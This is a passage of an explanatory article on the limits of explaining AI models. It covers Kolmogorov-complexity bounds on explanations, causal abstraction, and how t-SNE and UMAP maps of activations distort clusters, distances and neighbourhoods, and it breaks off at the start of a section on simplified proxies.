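Anything made from a plot of a model's activations, such as a grouping of the dots or a caption, can't contain information about the model that the plot lacks.

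In the three-number layer from the first section, the sign of the third coordinate determines the model's answer, which carries one bit of information if "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the other two coordinates are independent of that sign, a plot of them contains no information about the answer, and neither does any caption based only on the plot. Colouring the dots by the model's answer would restore the missing bit, but that requires going back to the model.

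Chen and Golan (2015), in *What May Visualization Processes Optimize?*, point out that people routinely zoom in, ask for details and draw on their own knowledge, so the process is rarely a closed chain. *A Short Introduction to Information-Theoretic Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Chen, 2021) gives the example of a teacher who hears that the class average was 62% and can guess the spread of marks better than a stranger can. This doesn't contradict the inequality, since the teacher's advantage comes from knowing the class. Few people have comparable experience of a layer's activations.

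The inequality also doesn't show that any information was lost. For example, rotating a latent space is a step in a chain, but it loses no information. The argument also needs the premise that the display can hold less information than the thing it depicts.

Chen and Golan illustrate how quickly the capacity to hold information can shrink. A share price recorded every five seconds for an hour, at 32 bits per price, takes up to 720 × 32 = 23,040 bits. Averaging by the minute leaves at most 1,920 bits, and a line plot on which people can tell 128 heights apart leaves at most 420. If an analyst notes ten features of the line, each with eight possible values, the notes take up to 30 bits, and a decision to buy, sell or hold takes less than two. These figures are all maximums, and if the price never moved, a single number would record the whole hour perfectly. Whether a smaller display must lose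 something therefore depends on how much of the original's capacity the data uses.

### Shorter than the shortest description

For a model, Kolmogorov complexity makes "how much is really in use" precise. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that assigns an output to every input. An explanation is another function, g, which has the same inputs and possible outputs, approximates f, and is simple enough for people to interpret. The Kolmogorov complexity K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes g on a fixed, idealised computer. Rao's complexity gap theorem is then:

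if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

The constant c depends only on the choice of computer. To prove the theorem, suppose that g did agree with f on every input. They would then be the same function, so the shortest program for g would also compute f, and K(f) could not be larger than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler. (The proof doesn't actually need c, as long as both programs run on the same computer.)

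The proof is short because the theorem follows almost directly from the meaning of "shortest". The theorem covers future explanation methods as well as current ones, but only explanations that return an output for each input. It doesn't apply to a scatter plot until someone turns the plot into a rule for predicting the model's outputs.

Functions with no short description are very common. There are 1,024 ten-bit inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that assign "yes" or "no" to each one. By Rao's count of short programs, fewer than 2⁹⁰¹ of these functions have a program of 900 bits or less, which is under one in 2¹²³. But training doesn't pick functions at random, and the data models learn from has regularities.

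For a real model, K(f) is unknown, and no general procedure can compute it. The file of weights gives only an upper bound on it. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) proves a related limit. In slides for a talk, Suzuki and Wang estimate that a model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 billion bits even at four bits per weight. A person reading English day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. Nobody could practically read the file, which would take about seven years at that rate, but a much shorter program might compute the same function.

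### How often, and on which inputs?

Rao's theorem guarantees that a simpler explanation disagrees with the model on at least one input. Suppose a model reports whether a 100-bit number is even, but gives the wrong answer for a thousand arbitrarily chosen numbers. A program that computes this function exactly has to store the exceptions, which typically takes about 90,000 bits. The explanation "it reports whether the number is even" is much shorter, but it is wrong for a thousand of the roughly 10³⁰ possible inputs. Someone testing random inputs would almost never find one of these exceptions, yet they may be the only inputs that matter if, for example, they are passwords.

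*The Explainability Trilemma*, an essay on Rao's paper, makes the same point with a model that classifies retinal scans. A simple explanation could agree with the model on every realistic scan and differ only on physically impossible ones. The essay adds that this agreement is assured only while the inputs stay the same, and that a new group of patients or a new sensor could end that assurance.

The essay also claims that simpler explanations leave a larger area of disagreement, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. Rao proves only that the best available explanation can't get worse when the length limit rises, so a particular long explanation can still be worse than a particular short one. Rao also goes too far when he claims that any explanation simpler than the model must have a positive *average* error. The password example is a counterexample, because the short explanation's average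 error is zero if the thousand numbers never come up.

Suzuki and Wang's result links the length of an explanation to the difficulty of the task. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that a model gives to answer y on input x, and let e be a completely faithful explanation of how it responds to x, meaning that a fixed program can compute all those probabilities from e. If e has |e| characters of at most L bits each, then

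−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

where C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on the model. Someone who has e needs only about −log Q(y|x) further bits to pick out y, so the two together amount to a description of y. They therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest description. If the right answers are complex and the model predicts them well, which makes the first term small, the explanation has to be long.

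Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that the limit does not apply to simple tasks. A model that only repeats its input has a perfect one-line explanation. The inequality also places no practical limit on models that answer only "yes" or "no", because C(y|x) is then never more than a few bits, however complicated the rule behind the answers, though Rao's theorem does cover these models. Both results apply only to explanations that agree completely with the model. Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work and recommend explaining just the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

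### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, had reached a similar conclusion without the mathematics. If an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. Any explanation of a model people can't understand must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the reader doesn't know in which cases.

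Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how it reaches them. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data Rudin has studied, and she thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not depend on race beyond those correlations. The fitted model would then approximate COMPAS's scores while relying on an input that COMPAS doesn't use. Rudin would call such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

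The weak point in Rudin's main argument is the word "equal". A perfect explanation has to compute the same function as the model, but it can be written differently. A one-line formula can compute the same function as a file of a million weights, and only the formula is readable. Rudin anticipates this in a brief aside, where she says that the original model would then have been interpretable, which is true of the function but an odd thing to say about an unreadable file.

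### A large network with a one-line description

Modular addition is a good test of the difference. The task is to add two whole numbers, each smaller than a fixed number p, and subtract p if the sum is p or more. On a clock, p is 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Researchers usually choose a prime number for p. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) uses 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

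There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough to run a network on every one. Suppose the network answers all of them correctly. A table of the answers would take about 87,000 bits, and the network's weights may take far more. But the formula "(a + b) mod 113" is only 15 characters long, and a reader who has never seen the network can use it to predict every answer the network gives.

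Rao's theorem allows this because the line is simpler than the network but not simpler than the function the network computes. The network is a needlessly long way of writing that function down. Whether a short explanation must leave something out therefore depends on the complexity of the function, not on the number of weights.

The line does leave out how the network gets its answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on modular addition and worked out the method they had learned. The networks turn addition into rotation around a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. The network first represents a and b by the sines and cosines of the angles θa and θb, where θ is a whole multiple of 360°/p. It then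 combines them using identities such as

cos(θ(a + b)) = cos θa · cos θb − sin θa · sin θb

and finally scores each possible answer c by cos(θ(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only for the correct c. With a single θ and p = 113, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, so the margin would be very small. As *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* describes, the network uses several values of θ. The near misses for one value are mostly not near misses for another, so adding up the scores makes the correct answer stand out.

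Other networks learn other methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) summarises work by Zhong and colleagues, who named this method the "clock", found an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that a network can run several methods in parallel. The same one-line description fits all of these networks. It fully describes what they answer but gives almost no information about how they compute it.

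### Enough for a question

This suggests the main reply to the claim that every simpler explanation loses something, which is that loss is relative to a question. A display is *sufficient* for a question if any two models that produce the same display also have the same answer to that question. In symbols, if d(m) is the display of model m and q(m) is the answer, there must be a rule h with

q(m) = h(d(m)) for every m under consideration

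The same definition applies to displays of single activations. In the three-number layer, a plot of the third coordinate is sufficient for determining whether the model outputs yes. A plot of the other two is not, no matter how much of the variance it explains. In Kindlmann and Scheidegger's terms, a sufficient display may have confusers, but none of them changes the answer.

Chen judges a display by the decision it is meant to support because, he notes, it would be circular to define a good display as one that shows the useful information. Extra information is useful only if it changes the probabilities of the possible decisions, and it helps if it brings them closer to the truth. By this test, a display is sufficient if seeing the rest of the data would not change those probabilities.

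A sufficient explanation can still be hard to use. A model's full list of weights is sufficient for every question about what it computes, yet hardly anyone could answer one by reading the list. Sufficiency also depends on which questions were chosen in advance. Someone who has only the formula "(a + b) mod 113" can't work out what would happen if a damaged chip set one of the network's internal numbers to zero.

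### Exact under chosen interventions

That last question is about an intervention, a deliberate change to some quantity inside the model. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple account gets such questions right. It treats both the network and the account as causal models, in which each variable depends on others and an intervention can fix a variable at a chosen value. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) builds on a condition called exact transformation. It uses two maps, τ from states of the network to states of the account, and ω from interventions on the network to interventions on the account. For every intervention i in a chosen set, the account has to satisfy

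τ(network after i) = account after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. Kindlmann and Scheidegger's equation for pictures has the same form.

For example, suppose a small network adds three numbers a, b and c. It first computes h₁ = a − b and h₂ = 2b, and then outputs h₁ + h₂ + c. A simpler account has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c. τ adds h₁ and h₂ to get S. If someone sets (h₁, h₂) to (5, 4), the network outputs 9 + c. Setting S to 9 in the account gives the same output, and the two also agree for any other values of the pair. The account doesn't distinguish (5, 4) from (6, 3), but it still predicts the output correctly whenever h₁ and h₂ are set together.

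Now suppose someone sets h₁ to 5 and leaves h₂ alone. Their sum becomes 5 + 2b, which depends on b, so no single value of S corresponds to the change. The account is exact for interventions on the pair but doesn't cover interventions on just one of them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes this kind of abstraction as ignoring some of the original model's distinctions in a causally consistent way.

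Researchers usually test the match in real networks with *interchange interventions*. They run the network on two inputs, copy part of an activation from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the account predicts. In the example, the input (3, 4, 2) gives 9. Copying h₁ and h₂ from a run on (1, 1, 5) changes the output to 2 + 2 = 4, and the account also gives 4 when S is set to 2. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes measuring an account's fit by the proportion of such interventions for which the network's output matches the account's. This proportion depends on which interventions the researchers try.

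### When losing information is the purpose

Chen and Golan go further and count the loss of information as a benefit. Nobody can make a decision from 23,040 bits of share prices without discarding almost all of them, so a display that discards some has already done part of the work. They define the benefit of a step as

benefit = H(Z) − H(Z′) − D

where H(Z) is the entropy of what goes in, that is, its average uncertainty in bits, and H(Z′) is the entropy of what comes out. D is the distortion. It compares the probabilities that a viewer would assign to the original data, judging from the display, with the true ones. In their formula it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log₂(p/q) over all possible originals, where p is the viewer's probability and q the true one. Dividing the benefit by the cost of the step, in energy, time or money, gives the cost-benefit ratio.

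Suppose an activation is equally likely to be in any of four states, which takes two bits to specify. A display that shows only whether it is in the first two states or the last two conveys one bit and discards the other. A viewer who knows that all four states are equally likely has no distortion, so the benefit is one bit. A viewer who wrongly assumes that only the first state in each pair ever occurs has one bit of distortion, which cancels the benefit.

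Chen's favourite example is the London Underground map, which draws curved routes as straight and stretches of different lengths as equal. A passenger counting stops loses nothing by this. Someone unfamiliar with such maps may conclude that the track is straight, while someone who lives nearby can picture roughly where it bends.

The formula has problems as a unit of measurement. If a viewer assigns a probability of one half to a state that occurs once in a million cases, that state alone adds about 9.5 bits of distortion, far more than the two bits that could be lost. Chen acknowledges that the values can easily rise towards infinity, and he and his colleagues have looked for a version with an upper limit. A critic whose comment is included in *A Bounded Measure for Estimating the Benefit of Visualization* (2021) finds that search unconvincing, since the practical aim is to keep distortion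 small anyway.

A more basic problem is that the formula for a single step has no term for the question. A blank page has zero entropy, and a viewer who already knows how common each of the four states is would interpret it without distortion. The blank page therefore scores the full two bits, more than the display that separates the first two states from the last two, even though the viewer learns nothing from it about the current activation. The measure makes sense only after someone has specified the decision the display must support.

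## What does a two-dimensional map of a latent space lose or invent?

A plot of principal components shows the directions in which activations vary most, which may not be the directions the model uses. The two most popular alternatives, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to draw each activation near its closest neighbours in the latent space, at the expense of most other distances. The resulting maps are suited only to showing which points were close together, though readers commonly use them to answer other questions.

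### How t-SNE makes a map

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, dates from a 2008 paper by Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton. It starts with n points x₁, x₂, … in the latent space and looks for n positions y₁, y₂, … in the plane. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the procedure before examining how it fails.

t-SNE begins by turning distances in the latent space into similarities. The similarity of point j to point i is

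p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between the two points and the sum runs over every point except i. The numerator follows a bell curve, or Gaussian, centred on point i, so it shrinks very quickly with distance. The denominator makes the similarities of all the other points to i add up to 1. If σᵢ is 1 and the other points lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, their similarities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

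The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The user chooses a number called the perplexity, and t-SNE adjusts each σᵢ until

2^H(i) = perplexity, where H(i) = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

A point that divides its similarity equally among 30 others has a perplexity of 30, so the setting is roughly the number of neighbours per point. In the example above, the perplexity is only 1.7 because one neighbour gets most of the similarity.

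t-SNE then combines the two directions into one number for each pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. Similarities on the map follow a different curve, the Student t-distribution that gives the method its name:

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The best map is the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of similarities,

KL(P‖Q) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

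which is zero only if p and q agree for every pair. Each term carries the weight pᵢⱼ, so drawing true neighbours far apart costs a lot, while drawing unrelated points close together costs little. The program starts from a rough arrangement and moves the points in small steps. Pairs whose similarity on the map is too low attract each other, and pairs whose similarity is too high repel each other. For the first part of the run, most implementations multiply the attraction by a constant, a trick known as early exaggeration. The program ends near a local minimum, an arrangement that no small movement would improve, and a different start can lead to a different map.

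The mismatch between the two curves stretches gaps. Between distance 1 and distance 3, the Gaussian falls by a factor of 55, but the Student curve falls by a factor of only 5. If the nearer point sits at distance 1 on the map, the farther one has to sit at 10.4 to reproduce the factor of 55. In a full map, all the other points pull on these two as well, so the stretching is rarely this extreme. It is deliberate, because a plane has much less room than a latent space, and the points would tend to crowd together if the map used a Gaussian too.

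### What UMAP does differently

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) followed in 2018. As Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, summarise it, UMAP links each point to its k nearest neighbours and then looks for a map with matching links. It minimises a cross-entropy, usually written as

Σ [vᵢⱼ log(vᵢⱼ / wᵢⱼ) + (1 − vᵢⱼ) log((1 − vᵢⱼ) / (1 − wᵢⱼ))]

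where vᵢⱼ is the strength of a link in the latent space, from 0 to 1, and wᵢⱼ is its strength on the map. The first part of each term draws neighbours together and the second drives other pairs apart.

The two methods are more similar than their formulas suggest. *Reviewer #2* (2025), a conference poster that compares them stage by stage, attributes their main difference to how UMAP lays out the map, not to how it models relationships in the original space. De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in their review, *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, that UMAP's stronger attraction makes its clusters tighter and more pronounced.

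De Bodt and colleagues also applied t-SNE and UMAP to 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a list of 768 numbers. Both methods produced clusters that matched recognisable topics, such as video games and mathematics. UMAP separated the broad topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries. A plot of the first two principal components, which explained 6.6% of the variance, showed no clear clusters.

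### When does a cluster on the map exist?

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE can find real clusters. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) showed that its early steps pull the members of a well-separated cluster together, but left open whether several clusters might shrink onto the same spot. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proved that this doesn't happen when the clusters are round and well separated. Both proofs assume much stronger early exaggeration than people use in practice.

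But a reader of a map needs the opposite inference, from clusters in the picture to clusters in the latent space. Bergam and colleagues proved that the picture can't establish how strong the clusters are. Suppose we add the same constant C to every squared distance d² in the latent space. Then

exp(−(d² + C) / 2σ²) = exp(−C / 2σ²) · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

and the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of p(j|i), so it cancels. The similarities stay the same, and so do all the possible maps.

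For example, suppose there are two idealised clusters in which every point is at distance 1 from the members of its own cluster and at distance 10 from the members of the other. Adding 10,000 to the squared distances changes the distances to 100.005 and 100.5. The *silhouette score*, a common measure of separation, is the difference between the two distances divided by the larger. It is near 1 for sharply separated clusters and 0 when there is no separation. Here it falls from 0.90 to 0.005, but t-SNE still draws the same two clusters.

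One way to build the second data set is to give each point its own coordinate, equal to 70.7 for that point and 0 for all others. Random noise in thousands of dimensions has a similar effect. As Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, the property that exaggerates weak clusters can therefore also reveal real ones hidden by noise. A reader can't tell from the map alone which has happened.

They tried this on measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They constructed an "impostor" data set with far weaker clusters, and its t-SNE map was hard to tell from the original map. With UMAP, the clusters moved around, but the overall impression was much the same. In another test, they started with 200 points equally distant from one another and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. They designed the changes to produce different pictures, and the t-SNE pictures differed strikingly depending on which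 changes they made.

A map can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two overlapping clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE displayed as two clusters. When they added a single point at the average position of all the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. In high-dimensional space, points tend to be closer to the centre of their cloud than to each other. In a 2,000-dimensional Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each direction, two points are typically about 63 apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly all the others, and t-SNE draws them around it. One such point affected UMAP less, though several could still change the shapes of its clusters.

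Bergam and colleagues repeated the attack on 2,225 BBC news articles in five categories, using vectors from RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Adding 220 "poison" points could halve the map's silhouette score for the five categories. Ordinary data sets rarely contain points placed to hide clusters, so the experiment doesn't show how often clusters go missing in practice.

### Size, distance, gaps and outliers

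Jeon and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and user studies to decide which tasks suit t-SNE and UMAP. They judged both methods suitable for finding a point's neighbours, identifying clusters and spotting outliers, but unsuitable for comparing distances between points or clusters, judging how separate labelled classes are, or comparing densities. Given the results on impostors, "identifying clusters" is best understood as finding candidate clusters to check in the latent space. Most of the other judgements can be explained by the two methods' formulas.

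t-SNE mostly loses a cluster's *size* and *density* when it sets the widths σᵢ. If two distant clusters are identical except that one is ten times as wide, t-SNE makes σᵢ ten times as large for points in the wide cluster to reach the same perplexity. This cancels the difference in scale, so the similarities inside the two clusters are the same and give t-SNE no basis for drawing one larger or sparser than the other.

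*Distances between clusters* barely affect the similarities. When σᵢ is 1, the Gaussian is about 2 × 10⁻²² at distance 10 and about 10⁻⁸⁷ at distance 20. Both are effectively zero, so the procedure can't distinguish a cluster from one twice as far away. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025), which proposes a different mapping method, also warns about the relative positions and sizes of clusters in t-SNE and UMAP.

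A two-dimensional map can show empty space between clusters that doesn't exist in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people from 26 populations and noted that t-SNE and UMAP can both place a child of parents from different continents inside one cluster, although the child's genome lies between two. The gap on the map then exaggerates the separation between populations. They found a similar effect in brain cells sampled over months of development, where UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters, while some other methods showed a continuous path from early cells to late ones. Such maps could also mislead anyone studying whether a model represents a property by degrees or in distinct categories.

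The evidence on *outliers* conflicts. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the empty strip between it and all the other points by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if their diameter is less than 1). They proved that for large data sets this ratio can't exceed about 3.3 on any finished t-SNE map, no matter how far away the outlier was originally. In their experiments it seldom exceeded 0.2. The cause is again the denominator of p(j|i), which makes a point's similarities add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is a thousand times further away than usual, so some other point on the map always pulls it in.

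In a set of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, a principal component plot kept most of the frauds apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in. Jeon and colleagues' task covers deciding whether a point belongs to a cluster and finding doubtful labels. t-SNE may well help with that even if it conceals how extreme a point is, so the fraud result may not contradict their conclusion. In a principal component plot of LLaMA-7B, the first token's oversized activation squeezes everything else together. A t-SNE map would largely avoid this but would hide how unusual that token is.

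### Three points fit and four do not

A better method could avoid some of these failures, but others would affect any flat map. The simplest example is a set of equidistant points. Three such points form an equilateral triangle, which fits in a plane. If its sides have length 1, a fourth point would have to be at distance 1 from every corner. Only two points in the plane are at distance 1 from both the first and second corners. One is the third corner, and the other is √3 ≈ 1.73 away from it. Four equidistant points therefore don't fit in a plane, though they form a pyramid in three dimensions. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d + 1 equidistant points, so the 4,096-dimensional latent space of LLaMA-7B can hold at most 4,097.

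We can calculate what t-SNE should do with four such points. All pairs are equally similar, so p is the same for each. If we draw the points as a square with sides of length 1, q differs between pairs because the diagonals are longer than the sides, and the divergence is 0.017. Shrinking the sides to 0.1 makes the values of q nearly equal and reduces the divergence to about 0.00001. The divergence reaches zero only when all four points are in the same place.

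Li and Mossel (2026) proved in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* that, for any set of more than three equidistant points, every global minimum of the t-SNE objective in the plane (every best possible map) puts all the points in one place. The same happens for any data set of n points if the perplexity is at least n − 1, because all similarities are then equal, as they are for equidistant points.

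An exactly equidistant set is artificial, but random points in many dimensions come close. If x and y are points on a sphere of radius 1, then

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2x·y

and the product x·y is typically tiny when the dimension is high. In 4,096 dimensions it is usually around 0.016 in size, so most distances are within about 1% of √2. Li and Mossel proved that as the dimension grows, the best t-SNE map of such points puts almost all of them inside a circle that shrinks to nothing, and the remainder inside a somewhat larger circle that also shrinks. This proof assumes a fixed width σ for every point, whereas real programs set the widths by perplexity.

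Plotting software usually enlarges the picture to fill the frame, so a reader wouldn't see a single dot. But enlargement doesn't help much. According to another of their results, however you draw such points in a bounded area, if there are many of them, most must end up very close to some point that was far away on the sphere. This follows from the pigeonhole principle, because if you divide the picture into many fewer squares than there are points, most points have to share a square.

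Li and Mossel also give a data set for which the divergence stays above a fixed positive number on every map (again with fixed widths). Half the points lie at distance 1 from the origin and half at distance 2, all in mutually perpendicular directions. A low divergence would require each half to collapse onto a single spot. But pairs within the near half should have higher similarities than pairs within the far half, and two spots can't show this difference.

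Real runs of t-SNE stop at local minima, so these theorems don't describe what a user sees. Li and Mossel ran a standard implementation on 1,000 random points with a perplexity of 30. Points from a circle in two dimensions gave a mostly accurate curve with a break. In five dimensions, the map already placed many points next to false neighbors. In 20 dimensions, the points shrank together during early exaggeration, then spread out into a map that showed even less of the original arrangement. The final map was noticeably smaller only at 100,000 dimensions. One reason is that a perplexity well below the number of points forces t-SNE to narrow the widths, which magnifies small differences in distance.

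In a last experiment, Li and Mossel removed a band around the middle of the 20-dimensional sphere, leaving two caps. t-SNE drew the caps as separate clusters, as Arora, Hu and Kothari's theorem suggests it would, but the arrangement inside each cluster was uninformative. Li and Mossel suggest that t-SNE may sometimes work because it gets stuck in a good local minimum before it reaches a bad global one. Their own runs mostly supported a simpler explanation, that the map shows the large clusters correctly but loses the detail within them.

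De Bodt and colleagues found that distances between the Wikipedia paragraphs tended to be similar, even though the vectors that language models produce aren't random points on a sphere. They blame this similarity for the poor results of multidimensional scaling, a method for reproducing all distances. t-SNE and UMAP gave better maps of the same data because they are designed to preserve only which points are nearest to each other.

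### How many neighbours can a map keep?

Even that more modest aim can be impossible. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) reduces the original data to a network whose lines connect neighbouring points. In a good map, for some distance r, neighbours are less than r apart and all other pairs are at least αr apart. If α is 1 or more, a reader could recover the whole network by measuring distances on the map.

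Suppose a star-shaped network has a central point with six neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. On a map with α = 1, all six must be less than r from the centre but at least r from one another. Seen from the centre, any two of them must then be more than 60 degrees apart. Six such angles add up to more than 360 degrees, so this map is impossible. In a latent space with thousands of dimensions, one point can easily have hundreds of neighbours like this.

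Snoeck and colleagues proved that for the overwhelming majority of networks on n points, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to log n, even if α is well below 1. For exact recovery in ordinary Euclidean space, it grows in proportion to n. Their formula gives at least 666 dimensions for 10,000 points. With α above 1, the requirement still grows with log n even when the points form clear clusters whose members are all neighbours of each other.

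These figures apply to typical networks, which in this sense connect each point to about half of all the others. If each of 10,000 points has only ten neighbours, the general bound (with α = 1) is about 1.5 dimensions, which doesn't rule out a plane. So the theorem shows that two dimensions must fail for most sufficiently large data sets, but the damage on a particular map has to be measured.

### Counting false and missing neighbours

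For a chosen number k, say 10, each point has k nearest points on the map and k nearest points in the latent space. A *false neighbour* is among the k nearest only on the map, and a *missing neighbour* is among the k nearest only in the latent space. Each point has as many false neighbours as missing ones, because both sets contain k points, but the errors can differ in severity. With k = 10, a false neighbour could be the 11th nearest point in the latent space or the 5,000th.

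Two standard scores, which Jarkko Venna and Samuel Kaski proposed, take account of this. *Trustworthiness* penalises false neighbours and *continuity* penalises missing ones:

T(k) = 1 − A · Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k), where j runs over the false neighbours of i

C(k) = 1 − A · Σᵢ Σⱼ (s(i, j) − k), where j runs over the missing neighbours of i

A = 2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))

Here r(i, j) is the rank of j among the points nearest to i in the latent space, and s(i, j) is its rank on the map. The factor A keeps both scores between 0 and 1 when k is less than half of n.

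A map can score high on trustworthiness even when many of its neighbours are wrong. Suppose a map has 1,000 points, k is 10, and one of each point's 10 nearest neighbours on the map was its 50th nearest in the original space. The penalties add up to 1,000 × 40 = 40,000. Multiplying by A, which is 1/9,845,000, and subtracting from 1 gives a trustworthiness of 0.996, although a tenth of the neighbours are wrong. A map with randomly scattered points scores about 0.5, not 0. De Bodt and colleagues caution that scores for maps are difficult to interpret in absolute terms, partly because the best possible score for a data set is usually unknown.

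They used simpler measures themselves, measuring local quality as the fraction of each point's ten nearest neighbours that the map preserved, and global quality as the correlation between distances on the map and in the original space. Of the six methods tested across four data sets, including the Wikipedia paragraphs, t-SNE had the highest local quality, while principal components and multidimensional scaling had the highest global quality.

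### Are the maps worth drawing?

The sharpest dispute about these losses was in single-cell genomics, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells and routinely publish t-SNE or UMAP plots of the data. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023), Chari and Pachter argued that the plots are unreliable even for exploring data. According to a summary by Bergam and colleagues, Chari and Pachter's measurements showed that the maps had high distortion and often misrepresented both neighbourhoods and clusters. Lause, Berens and Kobak defended the plots in 2024 as useful in practice.

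Their measurements agree more than their conclusions do. Jeon and colleagues report that Lause, Berens and Kobak also found that t-SNE and UMAP represent global structure poorly. De Bodt and colleagues cite the same work among the single-cell benchmarks that support their own finding that t-SNE was best at keeping neighbours but worse than simpler methods at keeping distances. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a map that keeps some neighbours and few distances is useful.

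De Bodt and colleagues consider such maps useful, provided that readers treat them as a source of hypotheses. They report that maps have helped them find a cluster of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts, as well as mislabelled and duplicated samples. They advise against running further calculations on the two-dimensional positions and recommend using other methods to test whatever a map suggests. Their review isn't neutral in the dispute, since Kobak co-wrote it, as did Leland McInnes, who led the development of UMAP. But their advice would also protect readers who side with the critics from being misled by a map.

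These results come from data on cells rather than AI models. The mapping methods are the same, so their mathematical limits apply to both, but the amount of information lost may differ. In the two single-cell data sets that de Bodt and colleagues mapped, the first two principal components explained about 49% of the variance that remained after preprocessing, compared with 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs. Text vectors therefore appear to be harder to represent in two dimensions, and a good score on cell data is weak evidence that a map of a language model's activations is accurate.

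### How people use them

The same misreadings appear regularly in published research. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 publications outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite dimensionality reduction methods, and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They report that authors commonly interpreted the distance between clusters on maps that don't preserve it. Some labelled the axes "UMAP1" and "UMAP2", although a UMAP plot can be rotated freely and its axes have no separate meaning.

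Cashman and colleagues also found errors beyond the misuse of t-SNE and UMAP. Many papers looked for clusters in principal component plots, which are poorly suited to showing them, and several ran statistical tests on the reduced data as if it were the original. Most papers named their software but not optional settings such as perplexity. The researchers probably kept the defaults in most cases, but a reader can't rule out that they tried several settings and published the map that best fitted their hypothesis.

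Specialists in data visualization seem to misuse these maps too. Jeon and colleagues examined 136 papers on visual analysis, most of them by people who could be expected to know the literature on these methods, and found that 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. Neither survey looked specifically at research on the insides of AI models, so the rate of misuse there is unknown. Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use such maps. Several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism", meaning that reviewers would accept them without question. After interviewing eight experts on the methods as well, Jeon and colleagues concluded that years of papers warning about misuse had done little to prevent it.

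## Does a simplified picture still predict what the model does on new inputs?

Neighbour scores grade a map by comparing it with the activations behind it. They don't measure whether someone who has studied the map can predict what the model will do. To test prediction directly, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, took certain vectors inside a network and discarded everything that a low-dimensional plot of them would leave out. They then ran the network on what remained and compared its answers with the original's. They call the reduced network a simplified proxy. If a proxy matches the original on familiar inputs but not on new ones, an explanation based on the same few dimensions may also fail on those new inputs.

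### Four dimensions out of 32

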